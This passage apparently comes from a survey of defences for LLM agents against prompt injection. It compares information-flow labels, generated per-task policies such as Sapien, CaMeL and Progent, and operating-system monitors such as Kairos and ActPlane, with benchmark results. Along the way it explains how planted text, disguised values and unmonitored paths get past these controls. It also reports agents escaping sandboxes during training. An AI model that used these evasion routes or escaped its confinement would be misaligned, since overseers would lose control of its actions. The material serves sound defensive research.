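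Costa and colleagues also mention a more permissive approach, which tries to identify the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels, because the model had no other input.

### Choices that carry information

Even careful labels on data can miss an implicit flow, in which information passes through a choice instead of a copied value. For example, an agent might read whether a customer has a fraud flag, then send one of two standard messages. Neither message contains the flag, but someone who knows both can work out which customers have been flagged.

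FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data doesn't change the public results. It doesn't cover what an observer can learn from which sequence the agent followed. Noninterference, a stronger property, would require the public results to stay the same whatever the secrets were. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid publicly visible calls after the agent had read anything secret. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file has the same drawback.

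An attacker can also exploit the agent's choice between legitimate values. If an employee's request mentions both the warehouse and the accountant, planted text might lead the agent to send a document to the wrong one. A check that the address appears in the request would pass, because the request contains both addresses. CXI considers influence on the choice as well as the origin of the characters, so it rejects the recipient if the log or report could have affected the choice.

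FIDES can limit how much an untrusted source conveys. The planner may ask the second model a question that allows only "yes" or "no", and a policy can accept that answer even though the model read untrusted text to produce it. One bit is too small to hold an attacker's instructions, but it may be all the attacker needs. If the question is "Does the photograph show damage?", the answer could decide whether the shop pays 450. Several answers can also convey more together, since ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives.

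### When to relax a label

Useful work often requires an exception to the labels. Declassification releases secret information to someone who could not otherwise receive it. Endorsement accepts untrusted information for a purpose that normally requires trusted information. A typed release in CXI and a FIDES policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer are both forms of endorsement. PACT endorses a value with a certificate from a trusted procedure. The value keeps its original sources, and the certificate is valid only for certain roles. A check that makes an address acceptable as a recipient therefore does not make it acceptable as a command.

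An attacker who can trigger an exception doesn't have to defeat the labels. Robust declassification requires that untrusted information can't influence the decision to release a secret. Costa and colleagues achieve a form of it by allowing consequential calls only if nothing untrusted has influenced them. For example, the agent may email the sales figures to a new accountant when an employee asks it to, because the release is presumably intentional. The policy blocks the same email if the agent has just read a web page that could have prompted it.

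Bhattarai and Vu's gate needs a condition of this kind for its Declassify action, because planted text could prompt the model to propose it.

An endorsement needs equal care because it is a claim about what a check has established. A validator can confirm that a path lies inside the project without confirming that it points to the right file. Calling the path "trusted" from then on would hide that difference, so CXI ties each release to one field and PACT keeps the original sources.

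### Four conditions for carrying out the user's intent

Provenance addresses only some of what can go wrong between a request and its execution. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions that an agent under attack should meet at the same time.

| Condition | Requirement | A violation in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction. | A damage report causes the agent to issue a refund. |
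| Data flow integrity | Data in arguments goes only where its provenance permits. | A customer's home address ends up in an email to the courier. |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions. | A complaint wins a refund by calling itself an obvious case. |
| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it declares. | The refund tool also copies card details to a stranger. |

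They argue that the four suffice because an agent can only reason, construct an action or run a tool, and the conditions protect all three steps from attack. For judgment, they let J(q, d) be the decision on a request q after the agent reads data d. For any added text δ that does not affect the correct answer, they require

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

An agent that approves every refund satisfies this equation, so satisfying the equation protects decisions from manipulation but does not make them correct. The equation is also hard to test, because someone must first determine which text is irrelevant.

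Provenance can't enforce judgment integrity. The shop wants the customer's complaint to influence the refund decision, but provenance can't separate the facts in the complaint from the flattery, because both come from the customer. Provenance can't ensure tool integrity either, since a tool that misrepresents what it does may still receive legitimate arguments. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents.

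None of the eleven defences they assess meets all four conditions. CaMeL derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads untrusted data. They credit it with fully enforcing instruction integrity and data flow integrity, but not the other two conditions.

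## Setting the policy before the agent reads untrusted data

CaMeL plans before the agent reads untrusted text, so planted text cannot change the plan. Other designs apply the same idea to policies. Before the agent reads untrusted text, a model writes a new policy for each request, and ordinary software then enforces it. An agent needs the payment tool when an employee asks it to refund a customer, but not to summarize the inbox. A fixed policy would have to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

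### How Sapien works

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien* a policy engine of this kind, developed mainly at Google. Suppose an employee of the shop writes, "Refund order 12345 in full, up to 450, once the customer has agreed."

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model, the policy generator, receives the employee's request and the tools' documentation, and nothing else. It drafts a policy, criticizes the draft against a checklist and writes a final version.
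2. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, which changes state as the agent acts, like the monitors that Schneider described.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, Sapien checks whether the policy permits that call at this point in the task.
4. If it does, the tool runs, and Sapien stores the call's arguments and result for later checks. If it doesn't, Sapien tells the agent which condition failed, and the agent can try something else.

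In simplified form, the policy for this request might be:

```
get_order(order_id = "12345"), saved as order
then read_messages(order_id = "12345"), saved as messages
then issue_refund, once, if
    order_id = "12345"
    and amount <= 450
    and amount <= order.price
    and messages show that the customer agreed
```

Sapien has to keep track of the agent's progress and what the tools returned. Sometimes this history fits the policy in more than one way. For example, an inbox search could belong to either of two subtasks. Sapien then keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

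If code can decide a condition, the condition is a short Python function. If it can't, as with the customer's agreement, Sapien can send another model a yes-or-no question about specific pieces of text.

### Hostile data and fixed criteria

The generator doesn't receive the customer's messages, so text planted in them can't influence the policy. Sapien reads the messages later, when it enforces the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is safe because the data is only an input to a fixed check, so an attacker who controls the data can't alter the criteria.

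That is true, but an attacker may not need to alter them. Let P(c, o) be the policy's verdict on a call c when the tools have returned the data o. The attacker can't change P but may influence o, so the calls that could get through are

{ c : P(c, o) = allow for some o that the attacker can bring about }

A condition that doesn't depend on o holds for every call in this set. The limit of 450 comes from the employee's request, so no planted text can lead to a larger refund under this policy. But the condition on the customer's agreement depends on o, and a false message could satisfy it.

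| Condition on the refund | Source of the deciding value | Could an attacker satisfy it falsely? |
|---|---|---|
| The order is 12345 | The employee's request | No |
| The amount is at most 450 | The employee's request | No |
| The amount is at most the order's price | The shop's database | Only by changing the record |
| The messages show agreement | Text that outsiders can write | Yes |
| customer_approved = true | The agent's own tool call | Yes, by misleading the agent |

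The last row is the shop's original rule, which a generator could easily write if the refund tool still had that field. The rule would accurately reflect the request, but the agent could satisfy it by asserting the required fact. Requiring the customer's recorded confirmation would be much stronger, but the generator can write that condition only if some tool returns such a record.

Tiffany and colleagues accept that planted text may fool the model that answers yes-or-no questions, but they point out that its answers can only restrict what the rest of the policy permits. This protection is limited, as it is with a risk label that can only tighten a verdict. Without the question about agreement, the policy would allow a refund that the employee had made conditional, so a wrong "yes" still causes the harm the employee wanted to prevent.

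### How many attacks the policies ruled out

Most tests of prompt injection plant text and count how often the agent obeys it, so they measure the model's own resistance along with the defence. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that every yes-or-no question was answered "yes". They then looked for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task, using AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications.

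| Attacks ruled out | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The list does badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. Sapien's policies also allowed about a third of the 212 attacks. Of the attacks that remained possible, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, such as what the agent writes in a file or an email. Most of the others on Toolathlon were possible because the generator wrote a looser rule than it could have, for instance by naming a folder instead of the file.

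These tests are stricter than most, but they are not proofs. When the automated checks were inconclusive, the researchers judged the case by hand, so an attack they overlooked would count as ruled out. They also removed a general tool for running Python from every agent on Toolathlon, so the results don't cover agents with such a tool.

Agents using Sapien completed almost as many tasks as agents with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks. On 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 without. Some failures occurred because the generator had to predict what the data would look like. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the database listed "London Luxury".

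The delay was larger. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, including 148 seconds to write the policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the running time.

### CaMeL fixes the whole program

Sapien limits an agent that still reads everything and plans as it goes. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, leaves the agent much less freedom. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.

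If an employee asks the agent to give the customer on order 12345 the refund they want, the program could be:

```
message = read_message(order_id = "12345")
amount  = quarantined_model("What refund does the customer want?",
                            message, answer = number)
issue_refund(order_id = "12345", amount = amount)
```

Text planted in the message can't add a second refund or an email, because the program contains neither, but it can still change the refund amount. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to every value. These labels record where the value came from and who may read it, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that granted access. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the arguments and their labels. The shop could refuse any refund whose amount came from a customer's message, much as PACT sets a requirement for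 each argument. The program would then have to take the amount from the order record.

Because the program exists before anything runs, software can examine every path through it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, does this with a model checker, a tool that searches all the states a system can reach. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce a rule that the shop eventually sends a receipt for every refund. CaMeLoT could reject a program with a path that issues a refund but never sends a receipt, then show the language model that path so it can repair the program. The check covers the program's steps, not whether the mail server works, and it treats loops so cautiously that it may reject safe programs.

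The privileged model has to plan for results it will never see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that developers had to add a full description of each tool's output before the programs worked reasonably well. Writing these descriptions is a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

Planning before seeing any untrusted data is much harder when the agent works by clicking on a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan in advance that covered every likely situation. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

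Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack that a fixed plan doesn't stop. A misleading screen can make the program take a branch that the attacker prefers, even though the trusted model wrote that branch. A refund program that pays if a photograph shows damage has the same weakness. Capabilities could help with the refund program, because a policy function can check what a refund call would do, but a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning to check.

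CaMeL also takes time to run and maintain. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at a security company, write in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large organization would have to maintain a policy function for each of hundreds of tools. They give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%.

### Conseca's rules for each task

Sapien grew out of Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) presented in *Contextual Agent Security*. Conseca's generator also starts from the request, but it may read other material that the developer has declared trustworthy, such as colleagues' addresses and folder names. This makes the policy more precise, but an attacker who can choose a folder name could influence it.

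For each tool, Conseca's generator decides whether the agent may use it, sets patterns that the arguments must match and explains the decision in plain English. Ordinary software then enforces the patterns. In one example, the user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent".

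The condition on the recipient limits where an email can go. The condition on the subject restricts the agent much less, because the agent writes the subject and can put "urgent" in any reply, whether or not the email Alice received was urgent. The policy also lets the agent write to anyone at Alice's company. The prompt for the policy generator in *Environment Steering* (2026) includes a stricter example that allows email only to the recipient the task authorizes.

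Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now long out of date. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

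### Updates that can only narrow the policy

Conseca's policy stays the same until the task ends, so it can't reflect anything the agent learns in the meantime. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the policy to be updated during the task. Its rules permit or forbid a tool call according to the tool's name and arguments. Prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits. A model writes the first rules from the user's request.

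After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If it decides they may, it reads the result and proposes new rules. Text planted in the result can then influence the policy.

Progent responds by comparing the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

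An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update. Otherwise the update needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

| Event | Proposed rule for refunds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Order 12345, up to 450 | First policy |
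| The order record shows a price of 300 | Order 12345, up to 300 | Applied, because it is narrower |
| Planted text asks for more | Order 12345, up to 3,000 | Needs approval |
| Planted text names another order | Order 67890, up to 300 | Needs approval |

The agent cannot do anything that the first policy ruled out until someone approves an expansion. Planted text can still do some damage by narrowing the policy. It could remove a permission that the task needs or, if the policy allowed two recipients, leave only the wrong one. And if the first policy allowed refunds of any size, narrowing-only updates might never add a limit.

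Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% of the time on ASB, another benchmark. Progent lowered these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the results show that the model usually wrote good rules, but they don't show that the restriction on updates worked. The first policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

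*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax the rules. The solver blocks any such expansion until it is approved, but it can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would see few approval requests. Even so, a user who habitually approves them may not look closely at a harmful one.

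### Requests that leave the action open

An employee might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. No policy can name the necessary tools before the agent has read the list. Sapien's generator leaves a gap in the policy. Once the agent has fetched the page, the generator reads the list and writes rules for its tasks.

The generator then reads outside material, which the design otherwise forbids. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, as if its text were part of the request. An attacker who could edit the list could simply add a task without using prompt injection. This answer is fair if only people the employee trusts can edit the list. It is much weaker for a request to deal with the shop's inbox, because anyone can send an email and the employee probably didn't mean to let every sender choose the agent's tasks. In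 their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues treated any gap filled from attacker-controlled text as permission to do anything.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how attack success varies with how much the user's request leaves open. It sorted AgentDojo's tasks into those that specify everything, those that leave details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a named file, and those that leave the action itself to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the last group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two.

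Progent and DRIFT both restrict the agent to a plan based on the request. Attacks on either system succeeded in at most 11% of cases in every group, even when Ma and colleagues used a model to improve the attacks after each attempt. One reason is that, for many open requests, both systems permit only read-only tools. This stops the attack, but it also prevents the agent from completing tasks that require a change.

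The improved attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time overall against GPT-4o-mini with Progent. This is well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured, although they used a different model and mostly fixed attacks. Without attacks, Progent lowered the task completion rate by up to 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lowered the completion rate the most on four of the five models.

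A request that names the action can still be too vague. If an employee writes "refund Bob" and two customers are called Bob, Sapien permits a refund to either, and planted text could steer the agent to the wrong one. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could prompt the user to choose. As with Zhu and Wang's intent certificate, the model may also misread a clear request, and the software will then enforce the misreading exactly.

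### When the person making the request is the risk

All four designs trust the user. The shop can reasonably trust an employee, but its customer-service agent takes requests from customers, who may ask for more than they paid. A policy that faithfully follows such a request protects the customer from planted text but doesn't protect the shop against the excessive request.

The shop therefore still needs its own rules. Progent supports these as generic policies, which people write and which apply to every task. It checks them first and uses the generated policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call. A generic rule that forbids refunds above 500 holds whatever the customer asks for. But a generic rule that allows refunds up to 500 would override a generated limit of 40, so the shop should write its limits as prohibitions.

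## Checking effects at the operating-system boundary

The shop's prohibitions apply only to calls that reach the policy engine. If the agent can also run programs, it can write a script that changes files or contacts a server without triggering a rule about `issue_refund`. But the script has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file or the connection. A monitor near the boundary between the program and the kernel can check what the running program does, regardless of what the agent wrote about the action.

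Many agents run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and servers a program can reach. But an agent that follows planted instructions can still do a lot of damage inside those limits, because its job requires access to the user's files. So the monitor also has to check individual effects.

### How Kairos holds an effect back

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor, Kairos, for agents that run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one (the host). The virtual machine has three connections to the outside: the user's working folder, the network, and the terminal where the user gives the task and reads the answer. Kairos runs on the host and controls all three. Tool calls and scripts reach it as the same kind of event, consisting of an operation, a file or destination, and the data involved.

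Let e be an effect that the agent proposes and σ the trace, the ordered record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far. Kairos computes

δ(σ, e) ∈ {RELEASE, REFUSE, DEFER}

Deferring an effect means holding it back while the agent continues as if it had happened. Suppose a coding agent reads an installation guide with instructions to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block ordinary work, but this one will try to send a private key to an attacker.

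1. Kairos can't trace the script to a trusted source, so it defers the new file and keeps it in a staging area, a copy of the folder that only the agent can see.
2. The agent carries on and saves its work, which runs the script.
3. The script tries to send the key, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A judge reads the trace and discards the script. The judge can be a person, another policy engine or a second language model.

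The user's real folder never contains the script. A monitor that could only allow or deny would have had to decide at the start, before anything distinguished this script from a harmless one. The monitors that Schneider described can only halt a program. Hempel and colleagues note that a monitor that can also suppress an effect and insert it later enforces strictly more policies.

How long Kairos can wait depends on the effect.

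| Effect | How Kairos holds it | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | It changes only the staged copy. | The judge must decide by the end of the task. |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | It stalls the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. | A later step may need the real reply. |
| Fetching a web page | It cannot hold the request, because the agent needs the contents. | The judge must decide before the request leaves. |

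The prototype can hold only one group of connected effects at a time. If Kairos defers a refund and the agent then tries to email the customer that the money is on its way, the judge has to decide on the refund before the email can leave. Kairos also can't erase anything from the agent's context, so after a refusal it has to tell the agent that the refund never happened, or the agent may report it as paid.

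*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for code that agents run. The sandbox uses a simpler form of staging, in which it captures changes to files and then merges them, discards them or keeps them for inspection.

### What confinement guarantees

Hempel and colleagues use "confinement" for three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
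- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, because none of them depends on what the agent writes or intends. The agent controls only programs inside the virtual machine, and every connection from there ends at the monitor. It can hide an action in a script or lie about its purpose, but the resulting file operation or request still reaches the monitor. The virtual machine therefore ensures complete mediation, whereas a policy engine for tool calls does so only if the agent has no other way to act.

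The guarantees hold only if the three connections are the only ones and the monitor and the host work correctly. Kairos lets through all traffic to the language model's provider, so the provider must not be working with the attacker. Hempel and colleagues do not address escapes from the virtual machine, hidden signals such as the timing of requests, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

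*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of several agents that escaped their sandboxes during training. Its design puts the agent and the monitor in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. An agent that takes over its own machine, or even the host, still doesn't control the monitor. The monitor's machine also keeps the real passwords and keys. The agent gets fake ones, which the monitor replaces only in requests it has approved, so an agent that got around the monitor would have no working credentials.

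Across 12 tasks, this separation raised the average running time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The researchers measured these times on a development board that imitates the necessary processor feature, because no commercial chip had it yet.

Confinement covers two of the four conditions that connect a verdict to an acceptable effect. It ensures that every action is checked and that what leaves is what the monitor checked. For a local file, it also largely removes the problem of false descriptions, because the monitor holds the new contents themselves. It does not ensure the remaining condition, that the rules permit only acceptable effects, so a monitor that released everything would still satisfy all three of Hempel and colleagues' guarantees.

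### Why authorization has no such guarantee

Authorization means deciding which effects to release. In Kairos, the operator writes a policy that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. For each effect, Kairos works through three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
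3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

If the answer to both of the last two questions is yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise, it defers the effect to the judge. The judge cannot overturn a refusal.

An agent can defeat the check on where a value came from because Kairos cannot follow values through the model. Kairos only compares the model's inputs with its outputs, ignoring capitalization and spaces. An attacker's value therefore passes if it happens to be identical to a trusted one. Kairos may also fail to recognize sensitive data that the agent has encoded, because the data no longer matches the original. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may follow planted instructions completely but doesn't deliberately disguise values. If an agent does disguise them, only confinement still works.

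Labels on files have a similar weakness. The policy labels a path as sensitive, so the label can be lost if the agent moves the data to another file before reading it. Ordinary sandboxes have the same limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent programs, warns that sandbox rules match paths and operations, not a file's identity or the intent behind an action.

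The judge can also be wrong. It has to read the untrusted text behind a deferred effect, so an attacker can try to use that text to manipulate its decision. Even a judge that resisted every such attempt would have to infer what the user wanted from a request that is rarely complete.

### What deferral gained

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the judge.

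| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

In the last row, Kairos refused every effect that the policy could not approve by itself. Attack success stayed within the normal variation between runs, but the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks. This shows that the deterministic policy stopped most of the attacks, while the judge allowed legitimate work that would otherwise have been refused. The policy released 83% of the effects in ordinary runs by itself, so the judge didn't have to decide often.

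The comparison with CaMeL and Progent needs some caution because Hempel and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, once per configuration, and their figure for CaMeL is far below the 67% that Tallam and Miller give. Differences in the model and settings may explain part of the gap.

The differences were larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks where the agent discovers what to do as it goes. Progent and Kairos each let 1.7% of attacks succeed. Without attacks, the agent completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent, 51.7% with Kairos, and 53.3% with no defense. The researchers left out CaMeL because its program is fixed. A monitor that judges effects as they occur has an advantage over a plan made in advance because it doesn't need to predict them.

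Holding effects also lowers the completion rate on such tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often depended on something that had not yet happened.

Kairos had no clear advantage against adaptive attacks. On AutoDojo, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded against Kairos, about a percentage point more than against Progent. The successful attacks on Kairos exploited tasks that tell the agent to follow a document. The judge treated that instruction as permission for whatever the document contained.

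A more basic limitation is that these tests did not use the virtual machine. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so an adapter turned each tool call into an event that kept the tool's name and arguments. The policy also listed which argument of each tool held the destination. At the operating-system boundary, Kairos would instead receive file operations and web requests. The policy could express fewer rules about these, so more decisions would be left to the judge, and the benchmark results don't show how well that would work.

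In the researchers' measurements, the Kairos prototype added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request, which is tiny compared with the seconds a model may take to answer. These figures exclude the time the judge takes to reach a decision, and the delays could add up in work with many small files. One task in Abdollahi and colleagues' tests made 236,000 file requests, which would add more than seven minutes at 1.9 milliseconds each, although many would probably add less delay or fall outside the folder that Kairos monitors.

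### Fifteen paths and eight placements

How much a control misses depends on where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect. They then work out which paths a control would check in each of eight placements:

- no control at all
- a gateway between the agent's program and its tool servers, in three versions that differ in what else the deployment blocks or routes through it
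- the permission system built into the agent's program, with or without a gateway
- a policy engine inside the agent's program
- the kernel

The table shows nine of the paths.

| Path | Gateway | Permission system | Kernel | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call sent over the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tested |
| Tool call to a server on the same computer | Only if the deployment routes it there | Yes | Yes | Tested |
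| File or network operation by a tool's own code | No | No | Yes | Tested |
| Direct network connection | No, but a firewall can block it | No | Yes | Tested |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | Yes | Derived |
| Job handed to a scheduler to run later | No | No | Depends on the set-up | Derived |
| Process that keeps running after the call ends | No | No | Yes | Derived |
| Request from a tool server back to the agent's program | No | No | Yes | Derived |
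| Tool that changes only the program's memory | No | Yes | No | Derived |

Five paths cross a checkpoint only if it is in the kernel: operations by a tool's own code, local helpers, scheduled jobs, lingering processes and requests from a tool server. Adding a gateway to a permission system doesn't close these gaps, because neither is on any of these paths. When tested together, the two checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without a check.

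The tests replayed 15 fixed actions, with no language model choosing them, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. These actions covered only four of the 15 paths. Only one of those four, operations by a tool's own code, is among the five paths that only a kernel control can check. The researchers based the entries for the other 11 paths on their own analysis, which is plausible but could be wrong about a particular product.

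The kernel column also describes what a control in that position could check, not what an installed one checks. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, which attaches its checks to particular kernel operations at points called hooks. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls, which no hook covered, and a network message of a type it doesn't handle. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

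"Checked" means only that the action crossed a checkpoint, so a control with a bad policy could check all 15 actions and decide every one wrongly.

### What kernel rules catch inside scripts

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *ActPlane*, where they tested their tool on the problem it was built for. They used 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and 190 recorded sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule. A typical rule forbids the agent to save a new version of the code unless the tests have passed since the last change.

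ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from violations hidden inside a script or another file, where the tool call looked harmless. The rule about saving code applies whenever the version-control program starts, no matter which program started it. This doesn't conflict with Toyoda and colleagues' result, because a kernel rule can catch the forbidden program at the end of a chain of actions without producing a decision about the tool call at the beginning.

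A refusal from the operating system usually reaches the agent as a bare error such as "operation not permitted". When ActPlane gave only that kind of error, the agent complied after 31.4% of detections. When ActPlane named the broken rule and suggested a remedy, the agent complied after 97.7%. However, the version with explanations wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, while the version without explanations wrongly interfered with one.

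ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a heavy software build by at most 8.4%. In another test of 361 tasks that called for something harmful, the unguarded agent behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages or file contents, or changes inside another service, such as an upload or a database edit.

### One refund at four checkpoints

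The same refund of 450 looks very different depending on where a control sits.

| Checkpoint | What it could receive | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine for tool calls | `issue_refund`, order 12345, amount 450, customer_approved = true | Whether the amount is within the limit, and whether the agent has asserted approval |
| Proxy that decrypts web requests | A request to create a refund at the payment company, with a payment number and an amount | Whether this kind of request may go there, and the amount if someone has taught the proxy the company's format |
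| Kernel monitor that does not decrypt | A program connected to the payment company and sent about a thousand bytes | Whether this program may contact this address |
| Payment service | The shop's account, the original payment, earlier refunds and the new amount | Whether the refund exceeds what is left of the payment |

The kernel monitor is the hardest for the agent to avoid, but it has the least information about what the agent is doing. It can't distinguish a refund of 450 from a refund of 4.50, or from a payment-status query. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a kernel monitor receives paths, addresses and process history, but not the tool or conversation behind them. It also receives events from unrelated programs on the same computer.

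Zheng and colleagues studied 1,361 policies from coding agents' instruction files in 64 projects. A checker could decide about 45% of them from operating-system events. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned matters such as how the agent explains its work.

A proxy recovers some of the missing meaning. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that decrypts each request and applies rules to its path and method as well as its host. The report adds that these rules have to fit the task, not only the host. Kairos also uses a decrypting proxy.

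Checking effects solves the problem of false descriptions only where the monitor can observe the effect. It can observe an effect on a file, but for a refund it observes only a message asking another computer to act. Even if the monitor can decrypt that message, the message can contain an unsupported assertion such as `customer_approved = true`.

An approved address can also receive the wrong contents. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) asked an agent to upload a status report to an approved service. A sandbox without network access stopped planted instructions from leaking a secret, but it also blocked the report. When a program outside the sandbox forwarded requests to approved destinations, both reports and secrets got through. The experiments were small and used a single model, but the flaw is in the rule, which checked each request's destination and not its contents.

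Anthropic had a related problem in its own products. According to wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude*, a commentary on Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, files from a user's workspace went to an approved Anthropic address but ended up in an attacker's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network paths.

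### Why the service needs its own check

A refund takes effect on the payment company's computers, which the shop's monitors can't reach. A local monitor can stop the request, but it has no record that an employee refunded the same order a minute ago. Once the request is sent, no staging area can take it back. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorized remote services from Airlock's guarantees, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that catching changes inside services would require checks that can interpret each service's protocol.

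The shop could run a small refund service outside the agent's virtual machine and keep the payment company's key there. Before each payment, the service would apply the version of the refund policy that looks up the shop's records. The boundary monitor would block every other route from the agent to the payment company. It would need to check only the address, because the agent would be allowed to contact the refund service but not the payment company.

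This arrangement prevents the agent from paying without calling `issue_refund`, which it could do when it held a key to the payment provider. The boundary ensures that the request goes through the service, which checks the facts that aren't visible at the boundary.

Checking effects at the operating-system boundary works less well for a coding agent, whose most important effects are changes to files. No outside service has a record of what those files should contain. Kairos can stage 200 changed lines of code and show them to a reviewer, but a rule about paths and destinations can't be used to check whether the changes do what the developer asked.

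## Classifying actions with a second model

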